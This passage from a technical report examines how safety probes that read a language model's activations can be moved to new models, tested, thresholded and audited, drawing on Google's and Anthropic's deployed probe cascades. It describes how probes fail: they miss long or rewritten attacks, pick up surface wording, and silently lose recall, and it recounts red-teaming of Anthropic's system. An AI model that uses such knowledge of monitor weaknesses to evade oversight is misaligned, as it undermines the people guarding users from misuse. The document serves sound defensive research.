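GPT-OSS's mixture-of-experts design might explain its near-chance maths results, but it can't explain the safety failures in general, because Gemma-3-12B doesn't have that design. The maths results could also be due to differences in the text. GPT-OSS ran at its medium reasoning setting, and its first 128 tokens may be rough reasoning instead of the start of a written solution. A probe trained on written solutions could then fail even if the two models represented the same text in the same way.

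Source calibration does not predict such failures because it only shows which probe transfers best among models the developer has already labelled. Gemma and GPT-OSS seem to differ from those models in some way that affects safety probes.

### Directions shared across model families

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, had already found a similar problem with an earlier Gemma model in May. Their method, the anchor coordinate space (ACS), differs from that of Bakker and Louizos in several ways:

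- It subtracts the anchors' average activation before measuring anything.
- It uses cosines instead of angles.
- It reads one layer of each model.
- It takes its 300 anchors from 15 public benchmarks instead of the probe's training data.

Kim and Han used models from five families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma. For each of ten properties, they subtracted the average activation of negative prompts from that of positive prompts and expressed the resulting direction in anchor coordinates. Directions for the same property had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among the first four families, but only 0.19 between Gemma-2-9B and the others. For factual knowledge and science, Gemma's similarity to the others was slightly negative.

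They then trained probes on four model families at a time and tested them on the fifth. The average AUROC was 0.95 when the target was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, and 0.74 when it was Gemma. They don't report how well probes trained on Gemma itself would have done.

The 0.95 is inflated because, for four of the ten properties, the positive and negative prompts came from different benchmarks. The toxicity probe, for example, had to distinguish toxic online comments from news articles, and its AUROC was 1.00. These four properties averaged about 0.985 on the four families, while the other six averaged about 0.92.

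The probe closest to a safety monitor distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones. Kim and Han call this property "refusal", but the labels are based on the text and don't record whether the model refuses. On the four families, the probe scored 0.95 on new prompts from its own benchmark, 0.96 on XSTest and 0.81 on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests and benign ones on similar topics. On Gemma, the scores were 0.80, 0.78 and 0.68.

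One step did use labelled examples from the target. Kim and Han chose each model's layer so that directions for the same property agreed as closely as possible between families, and computing those directions takes labels. Choosing layers this way seems to have made little difference, since the average over all five families was 0.90 with those layers and 0.907 with the layer five-eighths of the way through every model.

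### When two models' angles agree

Anchored probes assume that a text's activations form similar angles with those of the anchors in both models. Moschella and colleagues state this as their core assumption. Angles stay the same if one model's activations are a rotated, reflected or uniformly enlarged copy of the other's, but not if some directions stretch more than others.

In the example with three anchors, suppose the second model triples the first coordinate instead of rotating the space. The text moves to (12, 3) and the anchors to (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−9, 4). The angles between the text and the anchors change from 0.64, 0.93 and 1.57 to 0.24, 1.33 and 2.48, and the score rises from 0.93 to 2.23.

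The linear-head theorem allows this kind of stretching, since any invertible matrix can relate the activations of two models with identical outputs. Identical outputs therefore don't guarantee that the models are alike enough for an anchored probe to work, but a fitted linear map could undo the stretching.

A shift also changes angles. If we add (10, 10) to every activation in the first model, the angles shrink from 37, 53 and 90 degrees to 0.6, 7 and 21 degrees. Kim and Han remove shifts by subtracting the anchors' average, whereas Bakker and Louizos's formula measures angles from the original zero point.

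With a little algebra, we can see what stretching does to an anchored probe. Take a probe on cosines, and ignore the lengths of the activations. If cⱼ is the weight on anchor aⱼ, the score is

Σⱼ cⱼ (aⱼ · h) = w · h, where w = Σⱼ cⱼaⱼ

This is an ordinary linear probe whose direction is a weighted sum of the anchors' activations. Suppose a matrix T converts the source's activations into the target's. The target's anchors are then Taⱼ, so the transferred probe becomes Tw. This is the rule for moving a steering vector, but a probe should become (Tᵀ)⁻¹w. Tw and (Tᵀ)⁻¹w point the same way for every w only if T is a rotation or reflection, with or without uniform scaling.

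In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the steering rule ruined probes moved into Gemma-3-12B but did much less damage to those moved into Llama or Qwen. Gemma is also the family where anchored probes performed poorly in both studies. Stretching may therefore explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it, because trivia probes transferred well to the same Gemma-3 model.

Bakker and Louizos tested the assumption more directly by checking whether safety probes transferred better between models whose distances between anchors agreed more closely. Over 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and random seed, the rank correlation between this agreement and the transferred probes' AUROC was only 0.146, and the uncertainty range included zero. A probe can evidently transfer between models without close overall agreement in these distances.

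One possible remedy is to whiten the activations, as in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026). Whitening rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. After subtracting the average activation, it replaces h · a with hᵀΣ⁻¹a, where Σ is the table of how the coordinates vary together. If the target multiplies every activation by an invertible matrix T, Σ becomes TΣTᵀ, and the T's cancel:

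(Th)ᵀ(TΣTᵀ)⁻¹(Ta) = hᵀΣ⁻¹a

Stretching therefore does not change whitened angles. But estimating an invertible Σ for activations of 4,096 numbers takes more than 4,096 texts, so the developer would need about as much text as for an activation map. Whitening also magnifies directions in which activations hardly vary, which may be mostly noise.

### How many anchors, and which ones

Using more anchors helped little. When Kim and Han moved probes to Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.952 with 75 anchors and 0.959 with 600. In the trivia experiments of Bakker and Louizos, results were mostly stable between 100 and 400 anchors, but on two-choice TruthfulQA they fell from 0.759 to 0.727.

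The content of the anchors should matter more, at least in theory. Two activations of equal length have the same angle to every anchor if they differ only in directions perpendicular to all the anchors. So a probe on the angles can't use the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests if no anchor has a component along it. Moschella and colleagues recommend choosing anchors from every class for this reason. In Kim and Han's pool, 80 of the 300 anchors came from safety benchmarks. Bakker and Louizos used all 600 of their safety training prompts as anchors.

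There is only weak evidence that poor coverage causes failures. Bakker and Louizos trained probes with BeaverTails anchors and tested them on Toxic-chat, then did the reverse. With no change of model, the BeaverTails probes scored 0.173 AUROC lower than probes trained on Toxic-chat, compared with a gap of 0.093 in the reverse direction. Toxic-chat examples were also slightly farther from their nearest BeaverTails anchor, averaging 69 degrees, compared with 68 in the reverse direction. But ordinary probes, which use no anchors, also did much worse when moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat than in the reverse direction, so most of the difference probably comes from the data.

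When both the dataset and the model changed, taking half the anchors from each dataset raised BeaverTails-to-Toxic-chat recall from 24.9% to 35.5% at a 10% false-positive rate. But it lowered the average AUROC over both directions from 0.750 to 0.704.

The developer also has to know which anchor in one model corresponds to which in the other. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) credits this known correspondence with making the conversion possible without training. The correspondence doesn't have to be exact. When Bakker and Louizos matched anchors by distances alone, they got about a fifth of them right, but probes using these matches still averaged 0.790 AUROC, compared with 0.832 for the correct matches and 0.548 for random ones. The wrong matches must often have paired anchors with similar positions.

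This tolerance has limits. On Toxic-chat, with models from different families, only 5.3% of the matches were right, and AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.688. Developers normally know which anchors correspond, but the result suggests that the anchors could differ somewhat between models. They could be translations of the same texts, for instance, like the pairs Moschella and colleagues used with Amazon reviews in two languages.

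## What a transferred probe still needs before deployment

With an activation map or a set of anchors, a developer can run an old probe on a new model without fitting anything to labels from that model. The developer still needs labelled examples to measure how often the probe is wrong on the new model. The old test set can be reused if its labels describe the text, but labels that describe the model's behaviour require newly judged responses. The developer also has to choose a new threshold, because a transferred probe can rank texts well and still flag far too many or too few.

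### Why AUROC is not enough

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but an operator who tolerates few false alarms will use only the strictest ones. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, compared safety probes on nine chat models and seven sets of prompts. A probe that combined measurements from every layer had an average AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.941 for the best single-layer probe. At a 3% false-positive rate, however, the all-layer probe caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts.

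Sim and Park trained each probe on the model it monitored. Moving a probe to another model makes the threshold unreliable as well, as Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, found with vision-language models. These models describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. For each of two models, the researchers trained a small neural network to warn of such mistakes as the model writes. It reads the model's attention (how much each new word draws on the image, the prompt and the earlier text) instead of the residual stream. They then tested each detector on the other model:

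| Detector trained on | Used on | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-8B | Qwen3VL-8B | 0.913 | 86.4% | 12.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3VL-8B | 0.800 | 82.7% | 34.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | 0.905 | 87.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | 0.857 | 92.9% | 33.6% |

Someone who looked only at recall would have approved both transfers. The Qwen detector even caught more of InternVL's mistakes than InternVL's own detector did, but only because it flagged more outputs overall, both correct and incorrect.

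A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but also lower recall. The bell-curve formula used earlier for rotated directions gives a rough estimate of how much. At the false-positive rate of InternVL's own detector, the Qwen detector would catch about 75% of mistakes instead of 92.9%. In the other direction, recall would fall from 82.7% to about 52%. The formula's estimates are 3 to 8 points too low on all four measured rows, so the real figures may be somewhat better. Some of the loss in performance therefore comes from a misplaced threshold, which is easy to correct, but the rest comes from worse ranking, which is harder to correct.

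The loss of ranking isn't surprising. The detector uses 1,156 numbers for each word, and 1,152 of them describe individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier words it draws on. Nothing in training makes a given head do the same job in two models. Hu and colleagues trained a new detector for a third model, Qwen3.5-9B.

### What unlabelled traffic can settle

A developer can choose a threshold that limits false alarms without labelling any data, as long as nearly all the traffic is harmless. Suppose the developer runs 100,000 ordinary conversations through the new model and sorts them by the transferred probe's score. A threshold just below the hundredth-highest score flags 0.1% of them. Some of those 100 may be harmful, which would make the false-alarm rate lower than 0.1%. If 20 are harmful, the other 80 are false alarms and the rate is about 0.08%.

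A probe's false-positive rate is at most the share of traffic it flags divided by the share that is benign. If at least 99% of traffic is benign and the probe flags 0.1% of all traffic, its false-positive rate is at most 0.101%.

The threshold is reliable only for traffic like the sample used to set it. Anthropic's researchers saw this with the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two text-based systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Refusing less than intended spares users some wrongful refusals, but it also lets more attacks through.

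A probe's recall can't be measured from unlabelled traffic alone, however much there is. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful and the probe flags 1,000. The overall distribution of scores would look almost the same whether the probe caught 90 of the harmful conversations or 10. Reviewers who read the 1,000 flagged conversations would learn how many of those are harmful, but not how many harmful ones the probe missed. If they found ten, it might have missed one or 90. Even if it had missed 90, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain only about one of them.

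Probabilities are harder to carry over than thresholds. A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts might give one text a 90% chance of being harmful. If only one text in a thousand is harmful in live traffic, the same evidence implies a chance of about 0.9%. To correct for this, the developer needs to estimate how common harmful texts are in live traffic and, after a transfer, check that the probe's scores are still equally strong evidence of harm. An operator who only needs to rank conversations and flag the top few can ignore the probabilities.

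### How large the test has to be

Measuring a probe's false-alarm rate takes little reviewing, because reviewers only have to read the conversations it flags. Suppose it flags none of 3,000 benign conversations. If its true false-alarm rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, zero false alarms in n benign conversations gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n.

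However, requiring zero false alarms can reject a good probe. A probe with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of flagging none of the 3,000 benign conversations. With 20,000 benign conversations, the developer could allow up to 12 false alarms and still conclude that the rate is below 0.1%, and the same probe would pass about 79% of the time.

Recall needs known positives, and many more of them than developers may expect. If a probe catches a share r of n positives, the 95% margin of error is roughly

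1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

With 100 positives and 80% recall, this gives a margin of 7.8 points either way, so the true recall could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many positives. The last column below assumes behaviour labels and a model that misbehaves on 1% of the prompts meant to make it misbehave, the lowest rate Bakker and Louizos found on BeaverTails.

| Positives per harm area | Margin at 80% recall | Positives for ten harm areas | Completions to generate and judge |
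|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 400 | ±3.9 points | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| 1,600 | ±2.0 points | 16,000 | 1.6 million |

The developer can't save work by judging only the completions the transferred probe flags, because the test would then omit every positive the probe misses.

Wu and Wei point out that each new harm area needs its own probe. False alarms also add up across probes, so ten probes that each flag 0.1% of benign traffic could together flag up to 1%. To keep the total at 0.1%, each probe would have to stay below 0.01%, and showing that would take a test on 30,000 benign cases with no false alarms.

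Large enough test sets exist for text labels. Wu and Wei set aside 36,000 test examples, half of them positive, for each of six tasks, which reduces the margin of error at 80% recall to about 0.6 percentage points. A developer could reuse all 216,000 examples for every new model.

Text labels also let the developer test the old probe on the old model with the same texts. Suppose the old probe catches 80 of 100 positives and the transferred one catches 75. If these results came from separate sets of 100, the 5-point drop would have a margin of error of about 11.6 points. On the same 100 texts, the comparison depends only on the texts where the probes disagree. If the old probe alone catches seven and the new one alone catches two, the margin halves to about 5.8 points without any more labelling, though that is still too wide to confirm a loss.

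All these figures assume independent examples. A hundred harmful prompts made from ten templates contain much less information than a hundred written separately, so the formula will understate the uncertainty.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on only 3,175 examples, most of them short, and tested them on kinds of traffic the training data didn't cover. Long prompts were the hardest of these. Many had a harmful request hidden at the beginning or end of several code repositories, and the benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

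| Probe design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weight for each token) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest point of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

When a probe averages its scores over a long prompt, a few harmful sentences barely affect the result. Using the highest score from anywhere in the prompt solves this, but a longer prompt also gives harmless passages more chances to score high by accident. Most of the researchers' further experiments used the highest score. Training on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive.

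The model was the same throughout. A simple averaging probe moved to a new model could therefore get an excellent result when tested on short prompts and still miss nearly every long attack. The test needs positive examples for each kind of traffic, which multiplies the numbers in the previous table again.

The threshold depended heavily on how the researchers weighed false alarms on ordinary traffic against missed attacks. When they gave false alarms ten times the weight, the chosen design flagged 0.7% of short benign prompts unrelated to cybersecurity. A ratio of 50 to 1, which they had used in an earlier version, lowered false alarms to 0.2% but raised the share of short attacks missed from 8.6% to 16.7%, and the share of attacks missed after another model had rewritten them as stories from 42% to 70%. So the developer has to decide how much weight to give each error before testing can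 show whether a transferred probe is good enough.

Kramár and colleagues got their best results by pairing a probe with a prompted classifier, in this case Gemini itself, instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful. The combined system, called a cascade, lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to the classifier. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cheaper setting still beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

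### Anthropic's cascade for Claude

Anthropic's system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also covers the model's responses. A linear probe reads the model's activations at every token while it writes. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

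This formula creates another calibration problem for a transferred probe. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 4 and the classifier gives it −2. The final score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3. If transfer halves the probe's scores without changing their order, its AUROC stays the same, but the final score drops to 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. The developer can correct this without labels by rescaling the new scores to match the average and spread of the old probe's scores on the same texts. If the transferred probe has also become less accurate, it should get less weight, and the developer needs labelled examples to work out how much less.

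Cunningham and colleagues first ran the system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, where it scored live traffic without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. They don't report how many of those refusals would have been correct, but the false-positive rate can't have been much above 0.05%.

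The second-stage text classifier protects users from the probe's false alarms, so the probe's threshold can be low. Setting it too low mainly adds computation. Nearly all the computation in such a cascade goes to the classifier, so escalating 11% of traffic instead of 5.5% would roughly double the total. Setting the threshold too high does more harm, because the classifier never checks what the probe lets through. If the probe escalates 90% of attacks and the classifier stops 90% of those, the system stops 81%. If a transferred probe escalates only 75%, the system stops about 68%, and nothing in the logs would show the drop. Even a perfect classifier couldn't raise this above 75%.

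Anthropic's evidence about attacks comes from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. Participants had API access to the guarded model and could earn up to $35,000. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but it doesn't measure recall, because participants repeat and adapt their attempts, and the model itself may refuse some requests that the probe would have missed.

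A low false-alarm rate on ordinary benign traffic can also hide a higher rate on scientific requests. In an earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers set a probe and their text classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. A team that moves a probe for weapons-related requests should therefore test it separately on harmless chemistry and biology questions.

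### What the two companies rebuild

Both companies seem to train the probe again for each model. Kramár and colleagues reused their probe designs on a second model, Gemma-2-9B, but trained new probes for it. Cunningham and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4's activations in their experiments and Claude Sonnet 4.5's in production. Each new probe also needs its own threshold. A developer could keep the text classifier when the guarded model changes, although the classifier's share of the final score might need adjusting.

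Google's labels describe prompts, while Anthropic's describe complete exchanges and came from a synthetic data pipeline or a classifier trained on such data. Both companies' labels depend on text that they can run through their next model, so they can already retrain a probe on old labels at little cost. These deployments are therefore weak evidence of demand for transfer.

Neither team answers the most important questions about transfer: whether anyone tried the previous model's probe on the new one, how long it takes to build a replacement, and what safeguards a new model has in the meantime. Neither team reports recall on real traffic. Google's researchers say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but they don't report a live false-alarm rate.

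### A release sequence

A developer could combine these practices into six steps:

1. Extract activations. Before retiring the old model, run the mapping texts or anchors through both models, using the chat template of the deployed product. Store the old probe's scores on the test set for later comparison.
2. Transfer the probe. Fit the map or compute the angles, rescale the scores, and set a provisional threshold on benign traffic. Then freeze everything, so that nobody tunes the probe on the test set.
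3. Test it on labelled examples from the new model, separately for each harm area and kind of traffic, against pass marks chosen beforehand. If it fails, train a new probe on the labels.
4. Run it on live traffic without acting on its scores. Reset the threshold and have reviewers read what it flags. Another monitor has to protect the model during this time, and a text classifier can do so from the first day at a higher cost.
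5. Enforce its decisions, preferably by escalating to a second classifier before blocking anyone. Red-teaming belongs here as well as in step 3, because attackers have no reason to adapt to a probe that does nothing. The test should cover the whole system, since Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could themselves create jailbreaks.
6. Retest after every update to the model, because even light fine-tuning can spoil a probe, and after changes to the chat template, the maximum prompt length or the product. With text labels, software can rerun the test automatically.

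These steps need quite different kinds of access:

| Step | Access needed | Who normally has it | What an outside auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Internal activations of both models | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | The weights, or a service that returns activations |
| Transfer | Activations and the old probe's weights | The developer's monitoring team | The same, to repeat the fit |
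| Test | Labelled examples and the probe's scores | The monitoring team and its annotators | A private test set and a service that returns scores |
| Run without acting | Live traffic and permission to read flagged conversations | The operator's trust and safety staff | Counts of flagged traffic, and a reviewed sample with personal details removed |
| Enforce | Control over the software that serves the model | The operator's engineers | API access to the guarded model |
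| Retest | Notice of every change, and the stored test set | The team that releases updates | Notice of changes, and the right to repeat the test |

A company that rents a model through an API usually can't take even the first step, so it depends on the provider's probes.

Anthropic's red-teamers had the access described in the "enforce" row. Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system. An outsider with API access can show that the system can be broken, but can't easily tell whether the probe, the text classifier or the model's own training stopped a failed attack. A weak transferred probe could therefore go unnoticed because the other two stop the attacks it misses.

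To measure the probe itself, an auditor needs its score for each test text and the threshold in use. A developer can provide both without revealing the model's weights or the probe's. The auditor should keep the test texts private until the developer has frozen the probe, and should write new ones for later audits, since the developer will have seen the old ones by then. For behaviour labels, the auditor also needs the model's unfiltered responses, because filtering would remove the worst ones, which are the most important for the test.

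## Choosing between labelling, transfer and text classifiers

A developer who replaces a monitored model can label data for a new probe, move the old probe, or use a text classifier, which takes only prompts and responses as input. The developer can also take a detector trained on several earlier models and adapt it to the new one with some labels. The best choice depends mostly on whether the labels describe the text or the model's behaviour.

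| Option | Labels for fitting | Labels for testing | Unlabelled computation | Access to the old model | Run-time cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | Full set | Yes | None | No | Almost none | Many studies, and use at Google and Anthropic |
| Pretrained detector with a new adapter | Some, but nobody has shown how few are enough for a new model | Yes | None | Only to train the detector in the first place | Under 0.1 milliseconds per answer | One main study, on three models' wrong answers |
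| Learned map | None | Yes | Thousands of texts through both models | Yes, or its stored activations | Almost none if the map is linear | Several studies, with the best results on text labels |
| Anchors | None | Yes | A few hundred texts through the new model | No, once the probe is fitted | About 1% of the model's own work | Two main studies, with mixed results on new families |
| Text classifier | None | Only for the new model's responses | None | No | From almost none to a second large model | Wide use, but weak where the text doesn't contain the answer |

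A developer using text labels already has the labels listed in the second and third columns. The last row differs from the others because a text classifier gives a prompt the same score whichever model receives it. An old test on prompts therefore stays valid for a new model, but an old test on responses does not, because the new model writes different responses.

### Counting the labels

Suppose a company monitors M models for K kinds of harm. Each probe takes F labels to fit and V labels to test, and a label is one judgement about one kind of harm. With behaviour labels, the totals are:

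- separate probes: M × K × (F + V)
- transferred probes: K × (F + M × V)

The second formula assumes that the developer fits each probe once, on the first model, and tests it on all M.

Suppose there are five models and six kinds of harm, and that fitting a probe takes 10,000 labels and testing it on a model takes 3,100. The test set could be 3,000 harmless examples and 100 harmful ones, which is small by the standards of the previous section. Separate probes for each model need 5 × 6 × 13,100 = 393,000 labels. Transferred probes are fitted once and tested on all five models, so they need 6 × (10,000 + 5 × 3,100) = 153,000.

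Transfer saves no annotation with text labels, because the developer can run the same labelled texts through all five models. Both routes then need only K × (F + V) = 78,600 labels. Transfer may still save time or computation, since a few hundred anchors replace the training texts. It can also help a team that has the old probe but isn't allowed to see its training data.

Even with behaviour labels, the saving depends on how many labels it takes to fit a probe:

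| Labels to fit each probe | Separate probes | Transferred probes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 393,000 | 153,000 | 61% |
| 600 | 111,000 | 96,600 | 13% |
| 20 | 93,600 | 93,120 | 0.5% |

The middle row uses the training set size from Bakker and Louizos's safety experiments. At that size, most of the labels are for testing, and transfer doesn't reduce that number. Testing also takes a larger share of the labels when the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves on only 1% of prompts, V rises from 3,100 to about 10,000. If F is also 10,000, transfer still saves 240,000 labels, but that is 40% of the total instead of 61%.

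The formula for transfer holds only if every transfer works. When one fails, the developer has to pay for another F labels, but can reuse the test labels to test the replacement probe. Trying a transfer first therefore adds computation and some delay, but almost no annotation.

### A shared detector with a small adapter for each model

*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) tests an approach between the extremes of full labelling and zero-label transfer. Its detector, ACT-ViT, predicts a behaviour label, namely whether a model's answer is wrong.

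They started from the observation that the best place to probe varies between models. On questions about which actor played a role, the strongest signal was near the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B but in the last layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Probing the other two models at Mistral's best layer and token cost about 0.07 AUROC compared with their own best positions. ACT-ViT therefore uses the activations from every layer and every token of the answer:

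1. It arranges them in a grid, with layers along one side and tokens along the other, much like the pixels of an image.
2. It shrinks the grid to 8 rows by 100 columns, keeping the largest values from each group of neighbouring layers.
3. An adapter, which is one matrix per language model, converts every activation in the grid to a common width.
4. A vision transformer, a network originally designed for images, turns the converted grid into a score. All the language models share this network.

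The researchers trained the adapters and the shared network together on labelled answers from several models. For a new model, they froze the shared network and trained only a new adapter, again on labelled answers.

To test this, the researchers trained ACT-ViT on two of the three models and adapted it to the third, separately for each of five datasets. It beat the best earlier method in 13 of the 15 cases, by an average of 0.021 AUROC over all 15. But most of this gain seems to come from using the whole grid, because training on other models added very little when there were plenty of labels. The same kind of detector, trained from scratch on one model and one dataset, had an average AUROC only 0.003 lower than the adapted detector's.

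Such experience ought to matter more when labels are scarce, and one result is encouraging. On a set of general-knowledge questions, ACT-ViT with only 1,000 labels beat an ordinary probe trained on 10,000. However, the language model was Mistral, for which ACT-ViT already had an adapter trained on four other datasets, so only the questions were new. Bar-Shalom and colleagues didn't report how performance on an unfamiliar model depends on the number of labels, which a developer facing a cold start would need to know. The adapter is also much larger than a linear probe. Converting activations of 4,096 numbers to a common width of 128 takes 524,288 weights, 128 times as many as the probe has.

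### What happens without the adapter

In *ACTMAP*, Dardini and Calegari (2026) tested a detector that has no adapter. Their method, ActMap, averages neighbouring coordinates until every activation has 128 numbers, pools the layers into 32 rows, and summarises the tokens with 12 statistics, such as the average over each quarter of the answer. The resulting table has the same shape for every language model, so a detector trained on one model can run on any other.

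ActMap worked well on the model it was trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.825 over three models and four datasets. ACT-ViT scored 0.823 on the same data. But when Dardini and Calegari trained ActMap on two models and applied it unchanged to the third, its AUROC fell to 0.510. Moving it from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B gave 0.520, although the two models share a family and a tokeniser.

The coordinate problem applies here too, because the averages of two models' first 32 coordinates occupy the same place in the table but don't necessarily measure the same thing. Within a single model, shuffling the coordinates before averaging lowered the AUROC from 0.886 to 0.713, so the detector depends on which coordinates are averaged together.

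In an appendix, Dardini and Calegari also seem to report near-chance results for ACT-ViT with a frozen adapter, though the wording is ambiguous. The figures above are for ActMap alone. Dardini and Calegari didn't train a new adapter for the new model, as ACT-ViT requires, so their result doesn't contradict that of Bar-Shalom and colleagues. It does mean developers shouldn't expect a pretrained detector to work on a new model before adapting it.

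ActMap also gives an idea of how performance improves with more behaviour labels. On trivia answers from Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.815 with about 3,800 labels, 0.855 with about 9,500, and 0.886 with all 38,000. A developer could reasonably stop at a quarter of the labels and spend the rest of the budget on testing.

### Detectors from ten labelled pairs

If a good detector needed only a handful of labels, there would be little reason to transfer one. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues proposed a detector for breaches of written rules, such as data-protection law, in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (August 2026). They say it needs ten labelled pairs, each with one text that follows the rules and one that breaks them. The detector's direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups of texts.

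Its average AUROC was 0.952 over 20 areas of regulation, using activations from Llama-3.2-1B. According to the paper, the researchers fitted each direction on 40% of an area's 73 to 500 pairs, or about 29 to 200 pairs. They used another 20% to choose the layer and 20% to set the threshold.

The results for changed models better support the advertised figure of ten pairs. Sadhu and colleagues refitted the detector with ten pairs on nine models and several fine-tuned versions, and its AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the original. A developer could do this after every update. But the labels describe the text, and the developer could have reused them anyway, so the experiment doesn't show that ten pairs would be enough to detect a model's own lies or mistakes.

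The detector did worse on unfamiliar data. The researchers fitted one direction on ten collections of texts and tested it on an eleventh, repeating this for each collection. The average AUROC was 0.728, the same as for a classifier that only counts words. When the researchers set the threshold on other domains, false-positive rates ranged from 77% to 94%.

Ten pairs are also far too few to test a probe. If it detects eight of the ten positives, the margin of error on its recall is about 25 percentage points.

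### The case for text classifiers

A text classifier avoids the coordinate problem. It can protect a new model from the first day, including one the operator can reach only through an API. With text labels, it needs K × (F + V) labels however many models there are. If it judges responses, it needs fresh tests on each model, so it requires as many labels in total as transferred probes do. It still avoids the risk that a map or a set of anchors fails.

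There is also evidence that some probes do little more than a word counter could. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated malicious prompts from ordinary ones with over 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate, and above 95% in most cases.

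Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something innocent, so that a request for instructions to make a bomb became one for making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes correctly classified at least 83% as harmless. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing typical of the malicious datasets.

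The probes also failed on new malicious prompts. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but caught only 0.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Because HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, that 0.5% is the probe's recall at the old threshold. The probe might still have ranked those prompts above ordinary ones, in which case a new threshold would have helped. Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC for this test.

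The training data were also partly responsible. The ordinary prompts came from one dataset and the malicious ones from another, so a probe could separate them by style without learning anything about harm. Wu and Wei built their minimal pairs to remove this shortcut. But McKenzie and colleagues found similar mistakes even after filtering out giveaway words. Their probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its rating when they deleted the word "emergency". It could also rate prompts advocating "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes.

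A language model that reasons about the text can also do things that no fast detector has managed. Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios, in which each scenario broke one rule and followed the other, so a detector had to compare the scenario with the rule. For example, keeping data for 400 days breaks a 90-day limit but would be fine under a longer one. Their activation detector had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54, and two guard models, which are text classifiers built for safety, had 0.50 to 0.52. The best probe trained directly on these examples reached 0.670. A language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in one token and 0.849 when it could reason step by step. The step-by-step version was tested on only 40 of the 200 sets and used much more computation.

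### What activations add

These results don't mean that text classifiers can replace every probe. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts use the same alarming words, Tsatsos's probes clearly beat his text-only classifiers. In the experiment with unfamiliar collections, Sadhu and colleagues' detector tied with word counts on average, but on the regulatory cases it scored 0.783, compared with 0.523 for word counts.

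Those results show that activations contain information beyond word counts, but not that they contain information beyond the text itself, because a good language model reading the text can also tell killing a process from killing a person. For text labels, the probe's main advantage over such a model is that it takes less compute to run.

The stronger argument for activations is that they can reveal facts about the model that the text doesn't. A wrong date stated confidently reads just like a correct one. Semantic entropy, a text-only method, tries to detect such errors by checking whether the model's repeated answers to the same question agree in meaning. In Dardini and Calegari's tests, its AUROC averaged 0.67 over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.825 for ActMap. It also needs ten extra answers for every question.

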